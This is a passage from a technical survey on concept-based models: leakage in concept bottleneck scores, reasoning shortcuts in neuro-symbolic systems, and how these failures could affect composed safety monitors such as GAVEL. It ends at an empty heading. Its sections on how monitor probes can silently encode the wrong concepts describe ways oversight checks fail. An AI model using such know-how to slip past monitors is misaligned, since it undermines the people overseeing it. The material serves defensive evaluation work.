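Concept bottleneck models provide the most detailed evidence on whether concept scores measure the concepts they are labeled with. These models first predict named concepts and then predict an answer from them, the same two stages as in a composed monitor. Most of the experiments use images, a few use medical records or artificial data, and none uses a language model's activations.

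### Concept bottleneck models

In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) turned ordinary image networks into concept models by giving one layer a single output per concept and training each output to match human labels. One model graded arthritis in knee x-rays on a scale from 0 to 3, using ten concepts such as bone spurs. Another identified 200 bird species from 112 attributes such as wing colour.

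Such a model has a concept predictor, which turns the input into concept scores, and a label predictor, which turns the scores into an answer. In independent training, the label predictor learns from the true concepts and only receives predicted scores once training is over. In sequential training, the concept predictor comes first, and the label predictor then learns from its scores. In joint training, both parts learn together by minimising

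error in the answer + λ × error in the concepts

where λ sets how much the concepts matter. With a small λ, the model can sacrifice some accuracy on the concepts for a better answer.

| Training | X-rays: typical error in grade | Birds: wrong species |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% |

On x-rays, the concept models did at least as well as the ordinary network, and the sequential model matched it with about a quarter of the training images. This is better evidence than the simulations in the previous section that intermediate concepts can reduce the training data needed, although each x-ray needed ten extra labels. On birds, there was little or no reduction.

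Koh and colleagues also tested a form of distribution shift. They pasted each bird species onto its own type of background for training and shuffled the backgrounds for testing. The ordinary network misclassified 62.7% of the birds, compared with 48% to 50% for the concept models. Each attribute occurs in many species, so it appears against many backgrounds, which makes the background less useful for predicting it. The researchers warn that a different set of concepts might not help.

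Linear probes on the ordinary bird network, which was trained only to name species, got 9.3% of attributes wrong, while the concept models got about 3% wrong. The ordinary network may not keep every attribute in a form that a linear probe can find. Probes may work better on language models, because their activations serve many tasks.

The main attraction of these models is that a person can intervene by replacing a predicted concept with the correct value and letting the model recompute its answer. Correcting two of the ten x-ray concepts cut the error from over 0.4 to about 0.3. The independently trained model did best once all ten were correct. But in a joint model with a very small λ, supplying the correct concepts made the answers slightly worse, apparently because its label predictor relied on something in the scores other than the concepts.

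### Two kinds of leakage

Leakage is information in a concept score beyond the concept the score is named after. The usual definitions use mutual information, written I(A; B), the amount by which knowing A reduces uncertainty about B. Uncertainty, written H, is measured in bits, and a fair coin toss has one bit of uncertainty.

Let Cᵢ be the true value of concept i, Ĉᵢ its score, and Y the final label. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, distinguishes two kinds of leakage:

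Between concepts: I(Ĉᵢ; Cⱼ) > I(Cᵢ; Cⱼ)

About the final label: I(Ĉᵢ; Y) > I(Cᵢ; Y)

Threats are often rude, so knowing whether a text contains a threat legitimately provides some information about whether it is rude. A threat score leaks information only if it reveals more about rudeness than knowing whether the text actually contains a threat would.

Ragkousis and Parbhoo (2024), in *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models*, instead measure what the soft scores add once the hard concepts are known:

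I(Y; Ĉ | C) = H(Y | C) − H(Y | Ĉ, C)

Suppose a monitor processes equal numbers of phishing messages and shop newsletters, and "creating content" is true of all of them. Knowing this doesn't help tell the two apart, so one bit of uncertainty remains about whether a message is phishing. The probe gives a score of 0.95 to 80% of the phishing messages and 20% of the newsletters, and 0.85 to the rest. Every score is well above 0.5, so the probe identifies the concept correctly in every message. But someone who knows the score can guess correctly whether a message is phishing 80% of the time. The score reduces the uncertainty to 0.72 bits, so it leaks 0.28 bits.

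The two ways of measuring leakage about the label can disagree. It follows from the definitions that

I(Ĉ; Y) − I(C; Y) = I(Y; Ĉ | C) − I(Y; C | Ĉ)

The last term measures what the score loses by getting the concept wrong. A poor probe can leak a lot and still pass the simple comparison because this loss offsets the leak, so the conditional version is safer for an audit.

All these quantities have to be estimated from data, which is hard when scores are continuous or when each concept is represented by a vector. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues, 2025) proposes a measure for such vectors and validates it on synthetic data.

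### How a score picks up other information

A soft score depends on how far an example lies from the boundary between "present" and "absent". *Towards Learning to Explain with Concept Bottleneck Models* (Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues, 2022) shows the effect with four clusters of points on a plane. Suppose a probe's boundary is at height 0 and its score is σ(height), where σ is the squeezing function from the probe formula.

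| Height of the cluster's centre | True concept | Final label | Soft score | Hard score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Present | 1 | 0.88 | 1 |
| 1 | Present | 0 | 0.73 | 1 |
| −1 | Absent | 1 | 0.27 | 0 |
| −2 | Absent | 0 | 0.12 | 0 |

The concept does not help predict the label, because each label occurs once with the concept and once without it. The soft score, however, is different for every cluster. In Lockhart and colleagues' experiment, a simple classifier reached 85.6% accuracy on the soft scores and 49.5% on the hard ones.

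In the best-known demonstration, *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues, 2021), a network was trained to score two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", on images of handwritten digits from which every 4 and 5 had been removed. The correct value of both concepts was therefore always "no". A second network then learned to tell odd digits from even ones using only the two scores. Because the concepts never varied, it should have been right half the time, but it reached 69%. The first network had never received labels for odd and even, but its scores preserved some of the differences between the images, and the second network learned to use them. In a similar test with the 3s and 4s removed, Lockhart and colleagues got 67.3% with soft scores and 50.5% with hard ones.

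Concept scores can leak information even when the concepts are meaningless. Mahinpei and colleagues split images of the digits 0, 1, 6 and 7 with random boundaries and treated each boundary as a concept. Soft scores for 100 such concepts predicted whether a digit was odd or even with 92.4% accuracy. Hard scores reached 78.3%, so a long list of yes-or-no answers can also contain much more information than its labels describe. High accuracy from concept scores is therefore weak evidence that the concepts are the right ones.

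Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, trace the problem to the training goal. Training a score to predict its concept ensures that the score contains the concept, but nothing penalises it for containing other information. They measured how much the concept layer revealed about factors outside the concept list, beyond what the true concepts explained. On a set of simple 3D scenes, the layer removed 20.6% of the uncertainty about the scene's orientation, which was neither a concept nor relevant to the answer. On birds, the concept model retained as much outside information as an ordinary network (3.8% for both).

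They then added a penalty that pulls each concept's score towards one fixed value when the concept is present and another when it is absent. On the 3D scenes, the strictest version removed all the measured leakage, but accuracy on the final task fell from 100% to 30.1%, even though the model still predicted every concept correctly. With a weaker penalty, accuracy stayed at 100%, although the scores reduced uncertainty about the relevant outside factors by only 2.5%. Low measured leakage therefore does not guarantee that the answers depend on the concepts.

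Calibrating concept scores does not remove leaked information. Platt scaling, a common method, fits a smooth, rising curve that converts raw scores into probabilities. This changes the scores but keeps their order, so a later stage can still distinguish any scores it could distinguish before.

### When training rewards the leak

In the digit experiment, the concept predictor leaked information by accident. Joint training encourages leakage because passing on any useful information improves the answer. Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* by reducing the x-ray model to a single concept. Predicting the grade from the true value of one concept gives typical errors of 0.59 to 0.80, depending on the concept. Jointly trained models had errors of 0.44 to 0.50 with the same single concept, close to the 0.42 they reached with all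 ten, so the one output was carrying much of the model's information about the x-ray. Independent and sequential models stayed much closer to the error expected from the true concept.

A missing concept makes the problem worse. Mahinpei and colleagues generated data with three independent yes-or-no concepts and defined the label as whether at least two were true. They trained a joint model on only two of the concepts. When those two agree, they determine the label, and when they disagree, the third does. The best possible AUROC from the true values of the two concepts is therefore 0.875, but the joint model reached 0.999. Each of its two scores also predicted the missing concept with an AUROC of about 0.75, where 0.5 would mean no leak. Adding a spare output for the missing concept didn't reliably help, because the model didn't consistently use it for that concept. In a test on digits, forcing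 the concept representations to be uncorrelated didn't stop leakage either.

Margeloiu and colleagues also used saliency maps, which estimate each pixel's influence, to examine which parts of a bird picture affect each concept score. The wing-pattern score depended on the whole bird, and the leg-colour score did not depend on the leg. Maps in *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Concept Bottleneck Models Through End-to-End Explanation* (2023) likewise suggest that a model can predict an attribute of a body part without seeing that part.

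The method of labelling the birds probably contributed to this. Koh and colleagues gave every bird of a species the same attributes, by majority vote, so a network could infer a bird's leg colour by recognising its species. Margeloiu and colleagues acknowledge that saliency maps are also imperfect, but they found the same pattern in independently trained models, so keeping the final labels away from the concept predictor does not ensure that it detects the intended concept. A concept probe could learn a similar shortcut if, for example, its labellers marked all phishing messages as "urgent" without checking each one.

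### Hard scores and side channels

Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, describe an animal classifier with the concepts "fur" and "tail". Cats and dogs have both, so the true concepts can't separate them. A jointly trained model can still separate them by scoring fur slightly above tail for cats and tail slightly above fur for dogs. A person who checks the scores sees that both concepts are correct, but not that the difference between the scores encodes the species.

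Their remedy restricts the label predictor to true-or-false inputs. It is trained on the ground-truth concept labels. For a new image, the system draws 200 sets of true-or-false values according to the predicted probabilities and averages the resulting answers. This is a sampled version of ProbLog's sum over possible worlds. The average still reflects each concept's uncertainty, but the label predictor never receives the probabilities themselves, so it cannot learn to use the difference between 0.91 and 0.89.

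Havasi and colleagues compared the designs on birds and on hospital records. In the hospital task, the model predicts an early-warning score that adds points for signs such as low blood pressure or fever. The table gives the share of cases in which a model got every concept right and the share in which it got the final answer right.

| Model | Birds: all concepts | Birds: answer | Hospital: all concepts | Hospital: answer |
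|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft, independent | 48.1% | 72.8% | 38.7% | 45.9% |
| Soft, sequential | 46.1% | 73.9% | 38.7% | 47.6% |
| Soft, joint (λ = 0.01) | 0.1% | 82.1% | 32.1% | 47.9% |
| Hard | 68.0% | 79.5% | 38.7% | 46.6% |
| Hard, autoregressive | 81.4% | 81.7% | 41.0% | 48.5% |

The joint bird model classified the species correctly in 82.1% of pictures, but almost every picture had at least one wrong attribute. Koh and colleagues' joint model, trained with the same λ, predicted about 97% of individual attributes correctly. These findings are compatible because a 3% error rate across 112 attributes averages about three errors per picture. High average accuracy per concept is therefore weak evidence that every concept behind a given decision is correct.

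Correcting the concepts by hand improved the hard models and the independent soft one. The sequential and joint models got worse because each correction removed the extra information that their label predictors had learned to use. The comparison on birds somewhat favors the hard models because they had a more powerful label predictor.

The autoregressive model predicts concepts in sequence, basing each prediction partly on the earlier ones. It can therefore learn that fur and scales exclude each other, which separate scores cannot express. For a monitor, this would be one way to supply the joint probabilities that a rule layer needs when concepts are not independent. On the hospital data, each training pass took about six times as long.

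Hard scores also lose information when a concept is truly ambiguous, because the ambiguity can be informative and a threshold discards it. Lockhart and colleagues built a dataset in which one class consisted entirely of ambiguous cases. Accuracy was 99.7% with soft scores and 51.9% with hard ones. They raised the hard-score accuracy to 95.2% by running the concept predictor repeatedly with random neurons switched off, thresholding each output and averaging the results. The same method scored 49.7% on the clusters in the table above, where any success would have meant a leak.

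Hard scores can't help when the concept list itself is too short. Havasi and colleagues measure concept completeness as

completeness = I(Y; C) / I(Y; C, X)

where X is the input. A value of 1 means that the input reveals nothing more about the answer once the concepts are known. The phishing rule from GAVEL falls short of this, because the text shows whether a message is deceptive but none of the rule's concepts does.

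To handle an incomplete list of named concepts, Havasi and colleagues add a side channel, a set of unnamed true-or-false concepts that the model learns on its own. When trained on only some of the named concepts, models with the side channel were as accurate as the leaky joint models. Correcting concepts by hand still worked, although on the bird data it was less effective when only one or two groups of concepts had been corrected. The system can also compute its answer from the named concepts alone, by averaging over the values the side channel would usually take given those concepts. A person can then check whether the side channel changed the answer.

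Ragkousis and Parbhoo go further and locate the leak within a set of rules. They first fit a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions, to the true concepts. At the end of each branch, they check whether a question about a soft score, such as "is the score for thickness above 0.8?", would separate the remaining cases further. They require the same minimum number of cases per branch as before, so any new split must come from information in the score that the true concept lacked. The reduction in uncertainty from that split estimates the size of the leak. An auditor can then see which rules depend on leaked information.

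### The case for leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that researchers should stop trying to eliminate leakage. Concept lists are rarely complete, because labelling is expensive and nobody can foresee every concept a task will need. If an animal classifier's concept list lacks "scales", a model that uses only the listed concepts will have trouble identifying reptiles, however well it is trained. To be accurate, the model needs some information from outside the list.

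Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign if it meets two conditions. The representation must contain everything relevant to the answer that the named concepts leave out. It must also split into a part for each concept and a remainder, so that changing a concept's part affects the answer about as much as changing the true concept would. To encourage this, the paper adds a term to the training goal that penalises wrong answers when all the named concepts have their correct values. This trains the model to use the concepts where they help and the remainder for everything else.

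The main experiment classifies birds using only 22 of the 112 attributes as concepts. A leaky model, with 500 additional unnamed outputs and the new training term, correctly identified 73.3% of the birds, compared with 47.6% for an independently trained model without the extra outputs. Both predicted the 22 concepts about equally well. Correcting concepts also improved the leaky model's accuracy, and after several corrections it was more accurate than the independent model with all 22 corrected.

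Espinosa Zarlenga then compared each model's five largest weights for each species. On average, the leaky model trained with the new term shared 4.3 of the five with the independent model. Two independent models that differed only in their random starting point shared 4.5, while a leaky model trained without the new term shared only 2.0 with the independent one. By the field's usual measures, the well-trained leaky model was about as interpretable as the leak-free one. Espinosa Zarlenga concludes that critics need to specify what leakage damages before anyone can test their claim.

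The paper acknowledges limits to its argument. Some leaky models stopped responding to corrections when concepts were missing, and the explanations are only partial. Leaked information may also include accidental patterns that fail under distribution shift. The paper doesn't rebut this concern, on the grounds that the problem affects neural networks in general.

Strictly preventing leaks does not always reduce accuracy this much. When Almudévar and colleagues applied their strictest penalty to photographs of birds, animals and everyday objects, accuracy fell by only 2 to 4 points, though some outside information remained. Their concept lists were longer or better suited to the task than a random fifth of the bird attributes, so the loss of accuracy seems to depend mostly on how much the list leaves out.

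For a safety monitor, the accuracy argument is strong, because a missing concept can mean a missed attack. But an alarm record has to explain one decision, and the experiment doesn't test whether it can. The leaky model's 26-point advantage must come largely from its 500 unnamed outputs. Each output may have a small weight, but together they can decide the answer, and a record of the 22 named scores would not show this. Even a monitor that responds sensibly to corrections can raise an alarm for reasons outside its named concepts.

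A monitor with an incomplete concept list would do better to put the extra information in a separate score, openly labelled "other evidence", than to let it leak into the concept scores. The record can then include that score, and an auditor can see that the named concepts did not justify the alarm. If the information is hidden in the decimal places of the "creating content" score instead, the record looks complete when it isn't. R²-Guard already has something similar in its direct score for "unsafe". Nobody seems to have tested whether auditors make good use of such a score.

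### What this means for a monitor's rules

A hand-written rule over separately trained probes resembles independent training. Its construction never fits the rule to the probes' scores, so the rule can't learn that a score of 0.95 for "creating content" tends to mean phishing while 0.85 tends to mean a newsletter. The x-ray, bird and hospital experiments support this for trained label predictors, but extending it to probes on language models is an inference.

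However, the scores still contain the leaked information, and a probabilistic rule passes some of it on. If urgent wording raises the score for "creating content", it also raises the probability of phishing. Margeloiu and colleagues' results show signs of a similar effect. On six of the ten x-ray concepts, the independent model's error was slightly lower than the error with the true concept, by up to 0.05. Part of this difference may come from the advantage of a graded estimate over a whole number.

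Tuning probe thresholds on alarm labels can let leaked information affect the rule. Suppose a developer finds that newsletters cause too many false alarms and raises the threshold for "creating content" from 0.5 to 0.9. In the earlier example, this would remove 80% of the newsletters but also 20% of the phishing messages. The rule would look the same, but "creating content" would now partly mean "looks like phishing". A single threshold on the rule's final probability can have the same effect. Ragkousis and Parbhoo's trees show that thresholds fitted to final labels can exploit leaked information in concept models, but it is an inference that this happens in working language-model monitors. Developers can avoid the problem with probe thresholds by setting each one on labels for its own concept.

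Learning rule weights from the scores, or training a small model on them, corresponds to sequential training. The digit experiments show that a flexible second stage can extract a lot of leaked information, but a simple one seems to extract less. In Havasi and colleagues' bird test, where the soft models had a linear label predictor, sequential training improved accuracy by only 1.1 points over independent training. A Markov logic network with one weight per rule can probably exploit leakage even less, but none of these studies tested one. Kang and Li found that weights fitted to simulated scores worked about as well as weights fitted to real ones. Since simulated scores contain no leaked information about real text, this also suggests that simple rule weights gain little from leakage.

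Developers can check for leakage by training the same classifier once on hard scores and once on soft scores, then comparing the results on new data, as Mahinpei and colleagues suggest. If the soft-score version does much better, the concept list may be incomplete. The gap can also come from uncertainty about the concepts, so someone still has to examine the cases that account for it.

Joint training carries the greatest risk, and the evidence for this is the most direct, at least on images and artificial data. A monitor would be jointly trained if its developers used errors in the final alarm to retrain the probes. Writing the rule by hand would not remove the risk, because retraining could still change what the probe scores mean until the fixed rule gave the right alarms. This is one way to produce a reasoning shortcut.

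## Correct predictions from wrong concepts in neuro-symbolic systems

In a neuro-symbolic predictor, a neural network scores concepts and fixed logic derives the final answer from them. A composed monitor has the same structure. But developers of neuro-symbolic predictors usually label only the final answers, because labelling every concept is expensive. The network therefore has to find its own concepts that make the logic give those answers.

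A driving system might have the rule that the car must stop if there is a red light or a pedestrian. If the network gives an image 0.9 for "red light" and 0.2 for "pedestrian", DeepProbLog, a version of ProbLog that gets its probabilities from neural networks, sums over the possible worlds and gives "stop" a probability of 1 − 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.92. When stopping was correct, training raises this probability, and it can do so by raising either score, regardless of what is on the road. A network that classifies every pedestrian as a red light therefore stops as reliably as one that distinguishes the two.

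Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, survey research on this problem, known as a reasoning shortcut. Let g be the true concepts, α(g) the concepts the network reports, and β the rule. A shortcut is an α that gets at least one combination of concepts wrong but still satisfies

β(α(g)) = β(g)

for every combination g in the training data. Leakage adds information to a concept score, whereas a shortcut can replace the concept altogether. The error may stay hidden until someone changes the rule. Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, imagine reusing the driving network in an ambulance that may cross red lights in an emergency. It would then drive on when there are pedestrians on the road.

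### Two bits and their XOR

The XOR of two bits is 1 if they differ and 0 if they are equal. Suppose a network receives pictures of two handwritten digits, each a 0 or a 1, and outputs two bits, but is trained only on the XOR of the digits. The training set contains all four pairs, all labeled correctly.

The network fits the labels as long as it reports equal bits for equal digits and different bits for different digits. That leaves four options for each kind of pair:

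| Reports for 00 and 11 | Reports for 01 and 10 |
|---|---|
| 00 and 11 (correct) | 01 and 10 (correct) |
| 11 and 00 | 10 and 01 |
| 00 and 00 | 01 and 01 |
| 11 and 11 | 10 and 10 |

Every option on the left can be combined with every option on the right, so 16 assignments fit all the labels. One is correct and the other 15 are shortcuts. More data can't show which one is correct, because all 16 give the right label for every possible pair.

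Marconato, Teso and Passerini (2023), in *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts*, derive a general formula for this count. A label that follows from n different combinations of concepts contributes a factor of nⁿ, which gives 2² × 2² = 16 here and 4⁴ × 4⁴ = 65,536 for the parity of three bits. They also calculate how much two remedies reduce the count. One is reconstruction, where a second network must rebuild the input from the reported concepts, so the first network can't report the same concepts for two different pairs. The other is to label the concepts themselves for some of the pairs.

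| Remedy in the two-bit task | Assignments that still fit |
|---|---|
| None | 16 |
| Reconstruction | 2! × 2! = 4 |
| Concept labels for one equal and one unequal pair | 2 × 2 = 4 |
| Reconstruction and these concept labels | 1 |
| One network that processes each digit separately | 2 |

When a network processes one digit at a time, its output for each digit can't depend on the other, so the only shortcut left is to swap 0 and 1 throughout. Van Krieken and colleagues trained such a network 20 times. All 20 runs learned to predict the label, but 11 swapped the digits. Applying the rule "both digits are 1" to the swapped digits would give the wrong answer for 00 and 11.

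### When shortcuts arise

Marconato and colleagues (2023) trace shortcuts to four factors: the rules, the combinations of concepts in the training data, the training goal and the design of the network. A rule that gives every combination its own label prevents shortcuts. The rule "A or B" gives the same label to three of the four combinations of A and B, and safety rules tend to be similar because they reduce many concepts to one alarm.

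An example from the survey shows how much the training data matter. A network that learns to add from only 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5 can read 4 as 3, 5 as 6, 3 as 1 and 2 as 4, and still get both sums right. Adding 5 + 5 = 10 and 5 + 3 = 8 removes every shortcut, because the first new sum determines 5, which then determines 4 and 3, and 3 determines 2. A second task can also help. Marconato and colleagues state that training on both the sums and the products of the two original pairs would leave only the correct reading. This is wrong because swapping 4 with 5 and 3 with 2 changes neither the sums nor the products.

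The 2023 experiments first used complete data, with every combination of three bits or of two digits. The researchers trained 30 accurate networks with each of three neuro-symbolic methods. All of them learned shortcuts on three-bit parity, as did 83% to 100% on addition, depending on the method. None did when the networks processed each bit or digit separately. Swapping 0 and 1 throughout preserves the parity of two bits, so it still worked as a shortcut there, but it changes the parity of three.

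Separate processing was not enough when the data were incomplete. In the next experiment, the training set had only 16 of the 100 digit pairs, and each pair had two even digits or two odd ones. A network could swap the meanings of even and odd digits and still get every training sum right. The table gives F1 scores for the sums, then for the digits. F1 runs from 0 to 100 and is high only if a model finds most cases of a class and rarely mistakes other cases for it.

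| Remedy | DeepProbLog | Logic Tensor Networks | Semantic Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.1 / 0.1 | 98.1 / 0.3 | 99.3 / 0.2 |
| Some concept labels | 84.9 / 0.1 | 98.1 / 0.2 | 99.3 / 21.5 |
| Entropy term | 98.1 / 0.1 | 81.9 / 53.9 | 99.4 / 0.1 |
| Concept labels and entropy term | 91.9 / 88.0 | 98.2 / 98.6 | 99.4 / 41.5 |
| Both, plus reconstruction | 95.4 / 96.2 | 98.1 / 98.5 | 99.5 / 47.2 |

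The entropy term rewards a network for using all the concept values about equally often. Logic Tensor Networks treat truth as a matter of degree. Semantic Loss uses the logic only as a penalty during training and lets a network predict the label, which may explain why its concepts stayed poor. The other two methods learned good concepts, but only when the researchers combined remedies. A network could score 98 or 99 on the sums with almost any score on the digits.

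Real dashcam images gave a similar result. The system chose among four actions using 21 concepts. DeepProbLog scored 71.4 on the actions and 39.4 on the concepts. Adding concept labels raised the concept score to 60.5 but lowered the action score to 68.2. The researchers also trained a network on concept labels alone, froze it and then applied the rules, which is how a composed monitor with separately trained probes works. This version scored 60.3 on the concepts and 64.8 on the actions. Improving the concepts therefore lowered the action score by up to 6.6 points, although faulty concept labels for left turns may account for some of the loss.

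### A benchmark for concept quality

*A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2024) presents rsbench, a collection of tasks that allow reasoning shortcuts. The arithmetic tasks use sums and systems of equations over handwritten digits. The logic tasks use random formulas, or patterns of shapes and colours. The driving tasks use either the dashcam images or rendered 3D street scenes, where testers can choose which concepts appear together.

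Besides concept F1, rsbench produces confusion matrices, which show how often a model reports each concept, or combination of concepts, for each true one. It also measures concept collapse,

collapse = 1 − p / m

where m is the number of combinations in the matrix and p is the number that the model ever reports. In the XOR task, a network that reports 00 for both equal pairs and 01 for both unequal pairs uses two of the four combinations, so its collapse is 0.5. A network that swaps 0 and 1 throughout uses all four and has a collapse of 0, although every bit is wrong. A low value therefore does not replace a test against concept labels.

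The suite's formal procedure, countrss, checks for shortcuts before training. It translates the rules and the training combinations into a logical formula whose solutions are the assignments that fit every label. Standard software then counts the solutions, or estimates the number for larger tasks. With complete data on three bits, it found 6 assignments for AND and 24 for XOR. With only one training example, the XOR count rose to 192. These counts appear to include the correct assignment, since the 6 for AND matches the number of ways to order three bits, including the correct order. The counts are far below 65,536 because the procedure assumes that each reported concept depends on only one true concept.

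Bortolotti and colleagues then tested five kinds of model on the synthetic street scenes. They scored the actions first under the ordinary traffic rules and then under the ambulance rule.

| Model | Action F1 | Concept F1 | Action F1, ambulance rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 80 | 49 | 62 |
| Logic Tensor Networks | 82 | 46 | 72 |
| Concept bottleneck model | 60 | 61 | 45 |
| Ordinary network | 93 | 44 | 47 |
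| Network on CLIP features | 90 | 43 | 81 |

The network on features from CLIP, a model pretrained on images and their captions, lost 9 points under the new rule, compared with 18 and 10 for the two logic-based systems and 46 for the ordinary network. It also had the best score under the ambulance rule, so these results don't clearly favor explicit rules. This network is the closest match to a monitor that uses a pretrained model's activations. For the two models without a concept layer, the researchers extracted concepts from the activations afterwards, and they warn that this can add noise to the concept scores.

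### Identifying concepts and recognising ambiguity

Concepts are identifiable if the rules and the training data allow only the correct assignment. The survey presents a theorem for probabilistic logic: if no shortcut maps each true combination of concepts to a single wrong combination, then no shortcut mixes several wrong combinations either. A count of zero shortcuts of the first kind therefore guarantees that there are none of the second, provided that each input determines its concepts and the concepts determine the label.

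Checking only for pairs of concepts that could be swapped can miss other wrong mappings that fit the training data. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) constructs a case in which no swap of two concepts fits the data but a longer cycle does, as when a network reads 1 as 2, 2 as 3 and 3 as 1. The paper's method checks whether the whole set of constraints has a unique solution.

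The problem gets worse if a system learns its rules too. *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that predicts whether the sum of two digits is odd. Its training set has no pairs of an even digit followed by an odd one. The model can learn to report 1 for odd digits and 0 for even ones, and then subtract the second from the first. This gives the right label for every training pair, but an even digit followed by an odd one gives −1, which isn't a valid label. According to the survey, such systems can learn accurate concepts from concept labels and still not learn the correct rule. A monitor with a learned head over its concept scores has the same risk.

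*Right for the Right Reasons* (2025) describes a remedy that needs only one labeled image per concept class. It trains the network to classify other images by their similarity to these examples. On the task with even and odd digit pairs, this brought the predicted digits closer to the true ones.

A model can express ambiguity about concepts even when nobody can remove it. Marconato, Bortolotti and colleagues (2024), in *BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of their Reasoning Shortcuts*, train several concept networks to predict the labels well while disagreeing about the concepts as much as possible. One network may classify both pedestrians and red lights as red lights, while another may classify both as pedestrians. The average of their predictions is uncertain about these two concepts but confident about green lights, on which the networks agree. The survey reports that 5 to 10 networks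 are enough. This method doesn't identify the correct concepts, but it shows developers where concept labels would help most. *Neurosymbolic Diffusion Models* (2025) achieves a similar effect with a single model that does not treat the concepts as independent.

Monitor developers could run a simpler version of this check by training the same probes several times from different random starting points. If the probes disagreed about a concept, that would show that the training data don't settle it. Agreement would be weaker evidence that the data do settle it, because five runs would all agree by chance about 6% of the time if two readings were equally likely, and more often if training were biased towards one.

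### Tests for a composed monitor

Suppose a developer trains the four phishing probes only through the final alarm. Of the 16 combinations of concepts, 7 satisfy the rule and 9 do not, so the counting formula gives 7⁷ × 9⁹, or about 319 trillion, assignments that fit every alarm label. Linear probes could learn only a small fraction of these, but they could easily swap "tell someone to click" and "tell them to reveal personal information". Separate processing, which worked for digits, is not possible here because all the probes use the same activations.

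Giving each probe its own concept labels removes this freedom if the labelled texts are varied enough. But suppose every labelled text contains both a request to reveal information and a request to click, or contains neither. The "reveal" probe can then learn to detect the first request, the second, either one, or only both together. All four fit the labels perfectly, even though the developer labelled the concept. Marconato and colleagues note that the number of labelled examples needed to rule out every shortcut grows with the number of possible combinations of concepts.

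An evaluation therefore needs to measure concept accuracy as well as alarm accuracy, using conversations that people have labelled for every concept in the rule. A useful report would give each probe's F1 score and confusion matrix, and the share of correct alarms in which all the concepts were also correct.

Testers should also hold out whole combinations of concepts from training. In the phishing example, they could remove every text that asks for personal information without asking for a click, train the probes on the rest and test them on the removed texts. A "reveal" probe that had learned to detect requests to click instead would miss all of the removed texts. A random split would not expose this error, because the test texts would contain the same combinations as the training texts.

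The third test is to reuse the probes under a new rule, without retraining them or changing their thresholds. For example, a shop might allow its assistant to write messages that invite customers to click, but not messages that ask for personal information. If the probes for these two concepts had been swapped, the monitor would flag newsletters with links and let requests for passwords through, even though it had worked perfectly under the old rule. A single classifier can't be given a new rule without retraining, so a fair comparison would report how many newly labelled conversations the classifier needs to reach the same accuracy.

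### From digits to conversations

The counting argument applies to safety monitors as well as to digits and street scenes. When several combinations of concepts lead to the same alarm, a high alarm score isn't enough to tell which combination the probes detected. This is easy to study in small tasks, where researchers know the true concepts behind every input and can list the combinations in the training data. Both are much harder with real conversations, where people may disagree about whether a text "tells" its reader to do something.

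These tasks can't show how often probes on a language model would learn shortcuts, because none of the experiments trained such probes through an alarm. A language model has already learned to distinguish many concepts before anyone trains a probe, and Marconato and colleagues expect such pretraining to work partly like concept labels. They also cite evidence that large image-and-text models fail to identify some basic visual concepts, so pretraining may not be enough to prevent shortcuts.

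The small tasks may understate the danger because their rules are right and their concept lists are complete, so the correct concepts always fit the labels as well as any shortcut does. This isn't true of the phishing rule, which also flags harmless newsletters. If the training data label newsletters as safe, correct concepts produce false alarms, and a probe can improve the alarm score by failing to report "creating content" for newsletters. Training would then favor the wrong concepts, whereas in the digit tasks it favored neither the right ones nor the wrong ones.

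## Experiments with rules over a model's activations

GAVEL, the source of the phishing rule, trains its concept detector on texts written for each concept and never on the final alarms, which avoids the most direct way a reasoning shortcut can arise. The paper also compares GAVEL with a classifier that uses the same kind of activations but has no named concepts, so the results are direct evidence on whether concepts and rules help or hurt accuracy.

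### Training the concept detector

Rozenfeld and colleagues chose 23 concepts. Seven are directives to the user, such as to buy something or click a link. Three are tasks the model carries out (creating content, building trust and writing database queries). Six are behaviours, such as threatening or posing as a human, and seven are topics, such as taxation or electoral politics.

The detector learned each concept from 300 short texts that OpenAI's GPT-4.1 wrote to express it. One of the texts for threats is "If you don't come now I will get angry". Running such a sentence through the monitored model produced activations that matched the concept only weakly. The researchers therefore asked the model to revise the sentence while thinking about making threats, and recorded its activations as it did so. This made the detector more accurate.

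GAVEL's performance also depended on which activations it used. Attention outputs come from the step in which a layer brings in information from earlier tokens. With attention outputs from the middle and later layers of Mistral-7B, a small open model, GAVEL caught 95.5% of misuse conversations on average. With activations from another part of the same layers, it caught 82.3%, and false alarms on a set of harmless conversations rose from 1.0% to 20.4%. The single classifier used as a control in these experiments also used attention outputs, which matters because it could easily have lost the comparison just by having worse input.

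The detector is a recurrent network, which processes tokens in order and carries forward information from earlier ones. It outputs 23 scores between 0 and 1 for every five tokens. Running it adds less than 1% to the time the model takes to generate text. Adding a concept requires retraining the whole network.

Each training text counts as an example of one concept and as a counterexample for the other 22, so some labels are wrong. For example, "You will regret this unless you pay me", from the threat set, also tells someone to hand over money, but it is labeled as not containing that directive. The detector still learned to report several concepts at once. In 54% of the misuse conversations it caught, the scores for several concepts passed their thresholds together on some tokens, though the concepts may not all have been present.

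### From 23 scores to an alarm

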